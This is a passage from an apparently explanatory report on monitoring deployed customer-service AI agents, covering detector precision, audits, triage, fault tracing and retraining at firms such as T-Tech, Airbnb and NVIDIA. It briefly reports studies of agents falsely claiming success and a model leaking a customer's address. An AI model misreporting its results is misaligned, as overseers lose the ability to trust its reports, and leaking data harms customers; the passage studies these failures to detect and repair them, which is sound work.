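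The shop can also delete traces too soon. If it deletes them after 30 days and the man who was promised 60 days discovers the error on day 45, nobody can find out why the model gave him that answer. As a compromise, the shop could keep full traces a little longer than the longest deadline in the model's answers and allow only a few people to open them. After that, it could keep only the verdict, the cause and the version numbers.

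### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the retailer's detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that it flags one good conversation in 20. Each week it catches 400 of the 500 serious errors. It also flags 5% of the 99,500 good conversations, which makes 4,975 false alarms. Precision is therefore 400 / 5,375, or about 7%. The general formula is

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

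where r is the recall, b the base rate and f the false-positive rate. At five minutes per conversation, reading all 5,375 flags would take 448 hours a week, or the full-time work of 11 people.

Real detectors have the same problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. It measures how far the model's internal activations are from those in successful runs. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of its flags would be correct if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did. These figures imply that it catches a little over 60% of failures, so at the retailer's base rate only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

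The retailer can shorten the list of conversations to read by adding a second check or by raising the threshold. The table is based on a hypothetical second check that keeps 90% of the real errors and 10% of the false alarms, and a hypothetical higher threshold that lowers recall to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%.

| Method | Conversations to read | Errors among them | Precision | Errors missed |
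|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 5,375 | 400 | 7% | 100 |
| Original detector plus second check | 858 | 360 | 42% | 140 |
| Stricter threshold | 748 | 250 | 33% | 250 |

The second check can be slow and expensive, since it runs on 5,375 conversations instead of 100,000. The table assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both are judge models reading the same transcript, they will tend to make mistakes on the same conversations, and the second will remove fewer false alarms.

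Checking the agent's figures with ordinary code is more likely to help. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes code that uses the tool results an agent received to recalculate the total it reports. The code caught 60% of failures and flagged none of 63 good runs, while a statistical monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of the good runs. Sixty-three runs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 5%, though the code also flagged none of 64 good runs in a later test. The code can only check figures that it can recompute, so it would not catch a wrong return deadline.

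Instead of setting a threshold, the retailer could rank conversations for human review, as Naagarajan and Streif recommend doing with a monitor like theirs. If staff can read 800 conversations a week, they read the 800 with the highest scores, and the best detector is the one that puts the most real errors in that list. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares detectors this way in simulated customer service, where the errors are agents' false claims of success. For the same amount of human reading, simple classifiers trained on known outcomes found four to eight times as many of these false claims as the best judge model.

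A company could also use a monitor to find its model's failures and quietly discard the evidence. Naagarajan and Streif therefore want the alerts to be part of the audit trail, so that deleting an alert leaves a record.

Reviewers who read only the highest-scoring conversations also never learn about the failures that the detector scores low. Jiang and colleagues divide their review slots among three groups: the highest-scoring conversations, those near the threshold, and a sample of low-scoring or rare ones. Their main figure is the number of confirmed failures divided by the number of all conversations, including unreviewed ones, which they note is only a lower bound on the true rate. For the retailer, this figure would be 0.4% with the original detector even if reviewers confirmed every error it flagged, while the true rate is 0.5%.

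### Auditing conversations that nothing flagged

In the invented example, the detector catches 400 errors and misses 100. A real retailer couldn't work out the number missed from the number caught. It would have to read a random sample of the 94,625 unflagged conversations to find out.

Suppose staff audit 600 unflagged conversations and find nothing wrong. If a share p of the unflagged conversations were bad, the chance of drawing 600 good ones would be (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.5%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound (roughly 3 divided by the sample size). The retailer could still be missing about 470 errors a week, and the detector's recall could be as low as 46%.

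To lower the bound to 0.1%, or about 95 missed errors, reviewers would have to audit roughly 3,000 conversations and find no bad ones, which would take 250 hours of reading. The retailer could spread this over five weeks if nothing important about the system or its customers changes in that time.

Finding no errors in a sample of 600 is also weak evidence that few were missed, because if there were 100 missed errors, the sample would contain none of them 53% of the time. A sample of 3,000 would contain about three on average, and finding three would put the upper bound at about 245 missed errors a week.

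The bound on the error rate assumes that auditors recognize every error they read. An auditor who doesn't know that the return limit is now 30 days will approve the 60-day answer. If auditors notice only 60% of errors, the bound from 600 clean audits rises from 0.5% to about 0.8%. Auditors should therefore check answers against the current policy and the tool results rather than judging whether they read well.

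Audits by people can find what automated tests miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies silent failures in one production agent system with 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks, nearly all of which passed during most of the incidents. The most productive way to find failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would. The team also had a language model criticize the previous day's output. It found real faults, including two of its own, but a sampling error once led it to report that text was missing when it wasn't. The study covers only one system and deliberately collected failures that the tests had missed, so the tests were bound to look bad. It still seems sensible to have someone occasionally try the support desk as a customer.

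### Estimating rare failure rates from fewer labels

Reading 3,000 good conversations is tedious and expensive, so researchers have tried to learn more from each label. The usual approach is to sample suspicious conversations more often, then give them less weight in the estimate to correct for the oversampling. A conversation with five times the normal chance of selection counts a fifth as much.

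*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines this weighting with sorting the cases into groups. On a private data set of 342,035 cases, 0.44% of them defective, 500 labels chosen this way gave an estimate about as accurate as 3,200 random ones would. That rate is close to the retailer's base rate, but the system was an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. On a credit data set where 19% of predictions were wrong, 500 labels chosen this way were only about as accurate as 700 random ones.

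The gain depends on how well the score identifies likely errors. Suppose 9,625 of the retailer's unflagged conversations score just below the threshold and the other 85,000 score low, and staff audit 300 from each group. If all 100 missed errors are in the first group, the typical error of the estimate is 56, compared with 126 for a plain random sample of 600. If 40 of the missed errors are in the low-scoring group, it falls only to 115. For the same reason, sampling by uncertainty does little to improve the estimated number of errors the model made confidently.

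Labelling equal numbers of answers from each group can make the estimate worse. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports tests that used 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on academic questions, with the answers grouped by confidence. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers from each group, but 2.46 points when larger groups got more labels. The model got about a fifth of these questions wrong, so the tests provide little evidence about rare errors.

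Another way to reduce human labelling is to combine a few human verdicts with many from a judge model. The correction formula given earlier first measures the judge's error rates, then adjusts its count. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the error rates and the corrected count together, and restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. They tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe answers, and the models they evaluated were small or old.

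Their analysis also shows how much more the judge's false-positive rate matters than its recall when failures are rare. A small error in estimating the false-positive rate causes (1 − b) / b times as much bias as an equal error in estimating recall, where b is the base rate of failures. This factor is 199 at the retailer's base rate.

Even rarer failures call for running the model instead of reading logs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers and repeatedly shift sampling toward unfinished ones that look likely to fail based on the model's internal activations. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates failure rates down to a few in 100,000 from 1,024 labeled outputs, though some estimates were far off when the sample barely covered the failures.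 That work used computer code, which software can test automatically. A retailer could use simulated chats to estimate in this way how often its model would leak an address, but the result would depend on how closely those chats resemble real ones.

### Triage

Suppose reviewers read the 858 conversations that pass the second check and confirm the 360 errors. Triage begins by removing duplicates, since three detectors may have flagged the same conversation, or one customer may have written four times about the same parcel. Removing them leaves, say, 330 separate cases.

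Next, staff group the cases by cause. Software can suggest groups from the trace, for example by collecting cases that share a retrieved page or a tool. The wording of a complaint is a poor guide to its cause, since a customer may ask "where's my money?" because of a wrong deadline, a failed refund or a slow bank.

| Cause | Cases | Average cost | Total | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's returns page | 140 | $15 | $2,100 | Help-page editor |
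| Refund tool selects the older of two orders | 45 | $80 | $3,600 | Software team |
| Model promises delivery dates it can't know | 100 | $8 | $800 | Whoever maintains the instructions |
| Model reveals another customer's address | 1 | Hard to price | | Privacy officer |
| Unexplained single cases | 44 | Varies | | Triage lead |

Ranking by number of cases would put the returns page first, but multiplying by cost moves the refund tool ahead of it. The address leak should go to the top anyway, because the harm may be serious and the shop can't undo it.

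*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that averages mostly reflect frequent, easy cases and hide rare, severe ones. It proposes software that sorts failures by severity, using a method adapted from failure mode and effects analysis, a standard technique in safety engineering. Traditionally, engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings. A stale page rated 5, 6 and 9 scores 270, while an address leak rated 10, 2 and 7 scores only 140. A company that uses such scores needs another rule to rank the most severe failures first, whatever their score.

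The number of flagged cases also understates how many customers a fault has reached. Once staff know that last year's page caused the fault, they can search every trace for that version, including those no detector flagged. They may find 900 conversations instead of 140. One of them could be with the man who still believes he has 60 days, and the shop can write to him before his 30 days run out.

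Each group also needs a named owner. Otherwise the analysis may not lead to any action, as happened at the coffee brand whose quality gate never used the judge's notes.

### Tracing the fault

To find the cause, a reviewer can go through the trace in the order in which things happened and stop at the first fault:

1. Routing: the software sent the message down the wrong path, for example by treating a cancellation as a return.
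2. Retrieval: the right help article exists, but the search didn't find it.
3. Documents: the search found the article, but the article is wrong or out of date.
4. Tools: the model made a correct call and got a wrong result.
5. Model: everything it received was right, and it still gave a wrong answer or took a wrong action.

The order matters because an early fault spoils whatever comes after it. Jiang and colleagues send a case to the owner of the faulty component even if the model also made mistakes later, since those decisions rested on bad information. Their own list of causes also includes cases where the judge was wrong to call the conversation a failure, and cases where a timeout or lost file left too little evidence for any verdict.

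Timing alone doesn't prove a cause. If refund errors rise in the week the instructions change, a busy sale may be the reason. Where possible, Jiang and colleagues replay the case, changing one component at a time. For the return deadline, staff could replay the question with the current page in place of the old one. If the model now answers "30 days," the old page was the cause. Some cases remain unexplained or have several causes, and Jiang and colleagues label them that way.

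An outside language model inspects the conversations, so the support model never judges its own. An analysis step writes up each case, and an independent reviewer challenges the write-up. Neither is given earlier quality labels or the support model's version, so both have to judge the behavior itself. The two cases the paper describes in detail took 18.5 and 26 minutes.

The 26-minute case was a false alarm. A frustrated customer wanted a refund for a canceled order, never got a refund status and was shown an order from the wrong merchant. But the lookup tool had returned no order number, so the rules allowed the model only to ask the customer to pick the order. The order it showed was a suggestion for the customer to confirm. The first review rejected the analysis, and the second concluded that the model had behaved correctly. Confirmed false alarms like this one go back to the screening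 model as examples of acceptable behavior.

Some tools are meant to identify the exact step at which an agent failed, but their accuracy figures can mislead. Naagarajan and Streif found that on three of their sets of simulated airline and retail runs, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures the agent had simply given up, so the labels marked the end of the run by convention. Replaying 596 failures from one model revealed a step that made success impossible in only 11% of them. For GPT-4.1 on the newer τ²-bench, the share was 63% for retail and 87% for telecom. A company that buys such a tool should first compare its accuracy with that of always choosing the last step.

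### Intercom's review queue

When one of Intercom's Monitors (described earlier) selects a conversation that needs human review, the software puts it in a Review Queue, assigns it to a reviewer and attaches the scorecard. According to Intercom, each conversation then has one of four statuses: "Not reviewed," "Reviewed," "Needs a fix" or "Fix complete."

If the random weekly sample includes a conversation in which the model gave the 60-day deadline, a reviewer who knows the current deadline fails the conversation on accuracy, marks it "Needs a fix" and adds a note suggesting that someone remove last year's page. A colleague removes the page and changes the status to "Fix complete." Managers can follow the scores over time and may notice, for instance, that quality on one topic fell after the help pages changed.

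Every flagged conversation in the queue has a reviewer and a visible status, so findings don't get lost in a spreadsheet. But each status covers only one conversation. If 140 conversations fail because of the same page, staff still need to recognize the common cause and search for other customers who got the same answer. "Fix complete" doesn't prove that the fix works, so someone should ask the model the question again before closing the case. When Intercom announced the product in March 2026, real-time alerts were only planned, so a serious case could wait until a reviewer opened it.

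### What NIST found about monitoring practice

The report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, is the broadest survey of these problems. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with government, industry and academic participants. (The text gives a total of over 250 participants, but the listed attendances of 33, 26 and 157 add up to 216.)

The most basic problem is a lack of trusted standards. Participants said it is often unclear what to monitor and how, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. They also wanted agreed baselines, with thresholds for how much performance can change before someone has to investigate. Good measures vary by use, so a standard written for a bank's assistant may not suit a shop's.

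Reviewers may not be able to keep up as a system gains users, and qualified staff are hard to hire. Pop-up surveys don't make up for a shortage of reviewers, because customers tend to ignore them unless they are unhappy. Customers may also not want to pay for monitoring, and companies have little incentive to share reports of their failures. Human factors, such as how customers interpret and react to answers, made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so researchers may have neglected them.

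The report doesn't measure how common these problems are. Its quotations come from notes, and the participants were already interested in monitoring. The workshops also took place well before Intercom released Monitors, so some complaints about missing tools may be out of date.

Two of the report's open questions are who is responsible for fixing an incident and who can act on a finding. Better tools would not settle either one. At the retailer, the reviewer who spots the 60-day answer may not have permission to edit the returns page.

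## Turning reviewed failures into fixes and retraining

Once triage has identified the causes, the retailer must choose a repair for each. Retraining the model is the best-known repair, but it is usually the slowest and the hardest to undo, and many failures don't come from the model. An editor with access to the returns page can fix the 60-day answer in a few minutes, whereas a retrained model that still received last year's page would probably keep giving the wrong deadline.

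### Matching the repair to the cause

The table lists the repairs roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Repair | Cause it fits | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a document | A help page is wrong, out of date or missing | Delete last year's returns page |
| Change an instruction or a tool | The model lacks a rule, or a tool returns wrong or incomplete data | Fix the lookup that selects the older of two orders |
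| Add a stored lesson | A situation keeps recurring and no document covers it | Record that one courier marks parcels "delivered" a day early |
| Fine-tune one component | One step, such as ranking search results, keeps failing on good input | The search finds the right article but ranks it 14th |
| Fine-tune the answering model | The model has the right information and rules but still answers badly on many topics | The model keeps adding details that aren't in the help articles |

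The order is only approximate, because a new tool can take longer to build than a small ranking model takes to train.

A wrong diagnosis can lead a company to pay for a fix that barely helps. In a test of their financial support system, Wu and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-27B with GPT-4o, which raised the share of questions matched to the right help article only from 81.2% to 81.9%. The problem was the order in which the language model received the articles, so they fine-tuned the ranking model instead. Both language models are now old, and a current one might handle a badly ordered list better.

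### Documents, tools and instructions

One way to find gaps in the help documents is to compare them with what human employees tell customers. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues did this for a referral bonus program at T-Tech in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026). Software split 2,760 past replies from human operators into 8,680 factual claims, then looked for each claim in the help documents and customer records available to the support model.

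About a quarter of the claims, roughly 2,190, lacked full support. Of these, about 1,130 depended on missing or incomplete customer records, 580 on missing documents and 480 on unwritten rules for handling cases. About half of the gaps therefore required better tools or data and could not be fixed by editing the documents. In one case, an operator had told a customer that a status update takes up to 96 hours. The documents didn't mention this, so an editor added it.

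The software grouped similar gaps and showed an editor five examples from each group. Analyzing the report took about a day, revising the documents about five days and building the tools about a week. In a test of 100 examples, the software found 90% of the real gaps, but only 66% of its flags were correct, so people had to review the gaps first. Some flagged information was already in the documents, and sometimes the operator was wrong.

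A company can quickly test changes to instructions if it keeps its traces. Wu and colleagues took 200 past sessions, froze the search results and changed only the instructions for the final decision. They checked which answers each edit fixed or broke before making the next one. The first edit, about matching the question directly to an article, raised the share of fully correct sessions from 79% to 83%. Two more rounds of edits added only half a percentage point. They tuned the instructions on the same sessions, so the gain on new ones may be smaller.

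Some companies improve their agents substantially without fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues used modular instructions and automatic judges to improve five deployed agents at Nubank, and they report higher customer satisfaction. They list fine-tuning as future work.

Instructions have limits, though, especially with smaller models. Stoianov and colleagues ran an automatic search for better instructions for Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. A judge model flagged 69% of its answers as unsupported or against the rules before the search, and 59% after. Fine-tuning the same model lowered the share to 8.6%. The much stronger GPT-5.5 reached 17.5% without fine-tuning, so a company that can afford a better model may have less reason to train its own.

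### What fine-tuning can add

Fine-tuning one component can require little data. Wu and colleagues trained their ranking model on 492 past questions, each with one correct article and seven plausible wrong ones. They also fine-tuned the language model that makes the final decision, using 117 pairs of a better and a worse choice. In 53 pairs, the better choice was to ask the customer a question instead of answering, and in 26 it was to answer instead of asking. In the other 38, the better choice was a different article. The table gives the share of 200 held-back sessions in which every turn was correct.

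| | Original ranking model | Fine-tuned ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision model | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Fine-tuned decision model | 90.5% | 92.5% |

These differences are small in absolute terms. The new ranking model fixed a net 4 sessions and the new decision model a net 8, and the researchers don't claim statistical significance. Together the two repairs fixed 12, which suggests that they addressed different failures.

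Fine-tuning the answering model is a larger job, partly because good training answers are hard to obtain. A human operator may give a correct answer based on a record that the model can't see. A model that copies such answers learns to state facts it has no way to check. Stoianov and colleagues therefore used operators' replies only as a partial guide. For each of 4,270 past conversations, the model wrote several answers, software scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Leaving out a bonus for searching the documents and some penalties, the score was

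score = p × (0.3 + 0.7 × c)

where p is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved evidence supports, and c is the share of the operator's verified claims that the answer covers. (The researchers adjusted c for whether the answer met the customer's need.) An answer that is fully supported but covers half of the operator's points scores 0.65. One that covers every point but has support for only half of its claims scores 0.50. The formula thus rewards complete answers but makes it unprofitable to pad them with guesses.

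The judge flagged 8.6% of the resulting model's answers, compared with 13.6% for a version trained to imitate GPT-5.5. The resulting model also answered more often than the imitation version (89% of cases versus 60%), but it addressed the customer's need less often (72% versus 80%). These tests used conversations that the old bot had failed to handle, so they were harder than average.

### A retraining cycle: trigger and data

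The retailer can retrain on a schedule, such as the first Monday of every month, or once it has confirmed a set number of failures with the same cause. A schedule is simplest, but it means retraining even when nothing is wrong and leaving new problems until the next date. With a count, if the retailer wants 117 examples, as Wu and colleagues had, and confirms 20 a week, it will wait about six weeks.

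Drift can also trigger fixes or retraining, but a change in what customers ask doesn't prove that the answers are worse. Borovkov and colleagues at T-Tech therefore track outcomes for each topic, including how often operators correct the system, how often customers return and how satisfied they are. If one of these measures crosses its limit, software stops automating that topic, while other topics continue as before. The model goes back to suggesting actions to operators, whose responses provide new training data.

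The next step is to turn failures into training examples, which must show the model what it should have done as well as what it got wrong. In Wu and colleagues' system, the employee who takes over a failed conversation sees up to 50 articles that the search found and marks the one that solves the problem. That article becomes the correct example, and the highest-ranked of the others become the wrong ones. Before training, the researchers also discarded 14 of the 506 examples because their labels were unreliable. Such checks matter because an employee may reject a good suggestion as a matter of taste.

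The company then mixes the corrected examples with older, ordinary ones, so that the model doesn't lose what it could already do. Borovkov and colleagues tried several mixtures. Training on 170,000 logged actions gave 71.3% accuracy on ordinary cases and 14.9% on hard ones, where operators had rejected an earlier suggestion. Adding 40,000 corrections raised accuracy on hard cases to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary cases stayed about the same, at 71.1%. With 40,000 logged actions and 40,000 corrections, accuracy on ordinary cases was only 59.1%, though that mixture was also much smaller.

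Engineers often leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, which saves computing power and makes the additions easy to remove. They also need to keep some conversations out of training for the final test, preferably later ones from different customers. Stoianov and colleagues did this with 500 conversations from two weeks later. The judge flagged 7.1% of the new model's answers and 11.2% of the imitation version's, so the new model's advantage wasn't limited to the test set they had used to choose between versions.

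### Release gate, limited release and rollback

The release gate should test whether a change fixes the failures that reviewers confirmed and whether it breaks anything that worked before. The retailer does this by replaying those failures along with ordinary conversations that went well.

The second test needs many cases because even a low rate of new errors can outweigh the fixes. Suppose the retrained model fixes 250 of the 500 serious errors a week but spoils 0.3% of the 99,500 good conversations. It then creates about 299 new errors a week, more than it fixes. As with the audits of unflagged conversations, finding no new errors only sets an upper bound on their rate. That bound is about 0.3% after 1,000 replays, which would still allow this much harm, and 0.1% after 3,000. Reviewers can save time by reading only the replies that differ in substance from the old ones.

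A replay covers only one reply at a time, because a different reply might have led the customer to write something else. Scores on past conversations can also favor the wrong version. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version with an extra reward for matching the content and style of operators' standard answers. In direct comparisons, a judge model chose this version 74% of the time, excluding ties. But this version did worse when the researchers released it to some customers.

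That limited release lasted nine days and randomly divided 19,118 customers among five systems.

| System | Closed without an operator | Change in operator time per customer | Critical errors in reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scripted bot | 63.3% | | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5, not fine-tuned | 85.2% | −29.2% | Not reported |
| Trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Trained with the style reward | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
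| Trained with the final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

T-Tech chose the last version. GPT-5.5 automated slightly more conversations, but the company wanted to control its costs and avoid depending on an outside provider. In a second test with about 17,500 conversations per group, the chosen system raised the share of conversations closed without an operator from 63.3% to 80.8%. A closed conversation isn't necessarily a solved problem, but the share of customers who came back within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%. The comparison was with the old scripted bot, so the gain comes from the new documents, tools and model together. The system only looks things up and can't issue a refund or change an account.

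T-Tech's rule was that fewer than 5% of reviewed conversation segments could contain a critical error. The new system met it, with critical errors in 0.7% of 722 segments. The same limit would be far too loose for the retailer, whose rate of serious errors is already 0.5%, because it would accept a model with nearly ten times that rate.

A limited release can't show small changes in the rate of rare errors either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 0.5% to 0.4%, the retailer would have to review about 70,000 conversations from each version. A limited release can still show a large increase in errors, or a change in something common, such as repeat contacts.

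Rollback means returning to the previous version if the new one does worse. It is quick only if the company has kept the old model with its instructions and confidence thresholds. A threshold of 0.8 may let through many more mistakes with the new model than with the old one. Borovkov and colleagues recalibrate the threshold after every retraining and first run the new model with an operator confirming the end of each session. Restoring the old model doesn't reverse refunds already paid, so staff also have to search the traces for customers the new model affected.

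### Airbnb's Agent-in-the-Loop pilot

Zhao and colleagues built the labeling into employees' ordinary work. In an Airbnb pilot for US customers, 40 support employees used a model that suggested replies, and the employees decided what to send. Customers wrote through a messaging channel where a reply could take hours, which left time for labeling. The pilot covered more than 5,000 cases, and each employee labeled about 11 a day. They did about as much work as colleagues who didn't label.

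For each case, the employee saw two suggested replies and supplied four kinds of label:

1. Which reply was better, and by how much.
2. Whether the employee would use it, and why.
3. Whether each document behind the reply was relevant.
4. What information was missing.

Software and human reviewers then compared the labels with what the employee had done, looking for mismatches such as marking a policy as irrelevant and then relying on it in the reply. Agreement was higher for labels from live work than for those from Airbnb's earlier process, in which people labeled old conversations in spreadsheets and other tools. It rose from 64% to 83% for preferences and from 44% to 92% for document relevance.

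Airbnb used the labels to retrain the search model, the ranking model and the model that writes the replies. Updates then took weeks instead of three months.

| Measure | Before | Trained on earlier-style labels | Trained on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents among the 75 retrieved | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
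| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap between the model's and people's citations | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained model's reply 60% of the time and the old model's 33%. Employees' use of the suggestions rose by 4.5%.

Most of the improvement in correctness came from retraining itself, and the live labels added a little more. The test cases also came from live labeling, which probably favored the model trained on labels of the same kind. The helpfulness score relies on two automatic judges that each agree with experts only about 80% of the time.

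One experiment tested whether filtering the labels helps. Before training, a language model removed inconsistent examples, which made up 14% of the search and ranking examples and 35% of the writing examples. With filtering, the share of relevant documents retrieved rose from 0.670 to 0.708 and the citation score from 0.112 to 0.131, but helpfulness and correctness hardly changed.

Another experiment, on about 2,000 cases, compared labeling during the conversation with labeling afterward. Timing made a clear difference only for missing information, where agreement was 76.5% for immediate labels and 63.9% for delayed ones, perhaps because employees forget what they had to look up elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording missing information at once and adding the other labels after the customer has a reply, which would make the method easier to use in live chat.

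The choice of training examples also mattered. Training on replies that employees clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109, so employees can evidently prefer a reply that isn't well sourced. Keeping only the preferred replies that employees also used raised the citation score to 0.137, with helpfulness at 0.718.

Mixing old and new labels worked better than using new ones alone. It raised the relevance of the top eight documents by 8% on older cases and by 4% on recent ones. The writing model used equal amounts of old and new data, while the ranking model worked best with twice as much new data as old.

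A company whose model answers customers directly can't copy this process unchanged. At Airbnb, an employee read every suggestion before it reached a customer, so each case could supply a label. When the model answers by itself, labels come only from handoffs, complaints and the small share of conversations that somebody reviews.

### NVIDIA's employee assistant

NVIDIA's feedback loop started from thumbs-down ratings. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions about topics such as benefits, policies and IT problems. It was available to more than 30,000 employees, and about 800 used it each week. A router, itself a language model, sends each question to one of seven specialized parts of the system. Another step rephrases the question to improve the search.

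In three months, the team collected 729 positive and 495 negative ratings. At about 2,000 questions a week, employees rated roughly one answer in 20. The team then looked for the causes of the negative ratings:

| Cause | Negative ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong route | 26 | 5.3% |
| Bad rephrasing | About 16 (estimated from a sample of 250) | 3.2% |
| Everything else | 453 | 91.5% |

In one routing error, the software sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. In a rephrasing error, it expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services." The team fixed both kinds of error, but even a perfect fix would have addressed only about 42 of the 495 complaints.

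To find training examples for the router, the team used a judge model, which flagged 140 routes as wrong. People confirmed 32 of them, a precision of 23%. The paper says the judge detected routing errors "at a rate of 77%," but 77% is the share of its flags that were false alarms. If the team had trained the router on all 140 flags without checking them, more than three quarters of the corrections would have been wrong.

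The team added the 32 corrections to 729 original examples, removed duplicates and used 60% of the remaining 685 to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 14% to 96%. The old router, which had 70 billion parameters, was equally accurate but took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.08 for the new one.

The 96% may also be a poor measure of how good the old router was. There were as many original examples as positive ratings, so the examples were probably questions the old router had handled well. If so, the old router would score about 96% (729 out of 761) almost automatically.

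For rephrasing, the team found 10 bad examples and chose 4 as patterns. A larger language model generated about 5,000 artificial questions with suitable rephrasings from these patterns. On the 10% kept for testing, the new model raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.5% and cut the time per question from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds. This test measures how well the model learned the artificial examples, and employees' real questions may be messier. Together, the faster router and rephrasing saved about a second on answers that took around 12 seconds.

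Shukla and colleagues show two corrected answers, but they don't report whether employees gave fewer negative ratings afterward. They recommend releasing changes to small groups first and preparing a rollback procedure, but give no measurements of either. Their analysis suggests that most of the remaining work is in searching, ranking and writing the answers.

### Does any loop start from an uncertainty score?

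Airbnb's loop starts from employees' labels, and NVIDIA's starts from users' ratings. Zhao and colleagues mention choosing highly uncertain cases for labeling, but only as future work.

No published account appears to describe a customer-service system in live use that starts retraining because its uncertainty scores have risen. The T-Tech system that Borovkov and colleagues describe comes closest. Its confidence score determines when an operator takes over, and the operator's actions can later become training data. The score can therefore affect the data used for retraining, but the decision to retrain depends on the outcome measures for each topic.

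The score comes from a second model, called a critic, which Borovkov and colleagues trained on suggestions that operators had accepted or rejected. In a test on past cases, the critic's precision was 74.7%, compared with 70.8% for the first model's confidence in its action, at nearly the same recall. A company that already collects such feedback from operators may therefore do better to train a critic than to rely on the first model's confidence.

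*Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) proposes a fuller version, designed for high-stakes decisions rather than customer service. The system accepts decisions made with enough certainty and sends the others to experts. It then uses the experts' corrections for fine-tuning, either periodically or after a significant drop in accuracy.

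The idea is reasonable because the model probably learns more from corrections where it is unsure than where it is already right. But collecting only uncertain cases would miss confident errors such as the 60-day answer.

### Learning without changing the weights

A company can also store what it learns as text for the model to look up. This works with a rented model, and staff can read or delete each lesson. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (Hazoom, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns users' factual corrections into short knowledge-base entries. The software tests each entry by asking the live system the original question and several rewordings. If the system fails to find or use the entry, the software rewrites it and tries again. In two assistants that businesses use for technical support, this made corrections easier to find and more likely to appear in answers, though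 the users' corrections still have to be right.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much an agent can learn this way. The agent attempted each of 97 simulated banking tasks four times and had to search about 700 policy documents. The tasks came from the same family of tests as the shop with the refund policy. After each attempt, the agent could write a lesson in the form "when this happens, do that" and look it up later. In one version, it was told only whether it had succeeded, while in another it was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table gives the average success rate over all four attempts.

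| Model | No stored lessons | Told only success or failure | Also given corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The averages include the first attempt, when the agent had no lessons about the task. With corrections, Mistral Large went from 9 solved tasks on the first attempt to 23 on the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Without stored lessons, their results stayed flat. Corrections helped much more than bare verdicts, so reviewers have good reason to write down the right answer when they mark a conversation as failed.

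The lessons also worked for a different model. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of tasks with lessons stored by Claude Sonnet 5, more than with its own. A company that switches models can therefore keep its lessons, but would usually have to repeat the fine-tuning.

A support desk would probably get worse results. The feedback was always correct and arrived after every attempt, while real feedback is often late, missing or wrong. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory software. The agent also repeated the same tasks, although the simulated customer's wording varied. On first attempts, when the store already held lessons from other tasks, the agent did about as well as one without any lessons. The lessons seem to have helped almost only with situations the agent had seen before.

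Stored lessons can also mislead the model. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral Large had solved at least once without them, it solved only 10 with lessons from corrections, though chance could explain a loss of that size. After solving a task, the model solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time.

None of these studies compares stored lessons with fine-tuning on the same failures. Lessons seem better suited to particular facts and procedures, such as the courier that marks parcels "delivered" too early. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a general habit, such as adding unsupported details, because no single lesson would come up in every conversation where the habit appears. Lessons also need an owner and a review date. If the courier changes its practice, the old lesson will mislead customers, as last year's returns page did.

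## How retraining on live conversations can make a model worse

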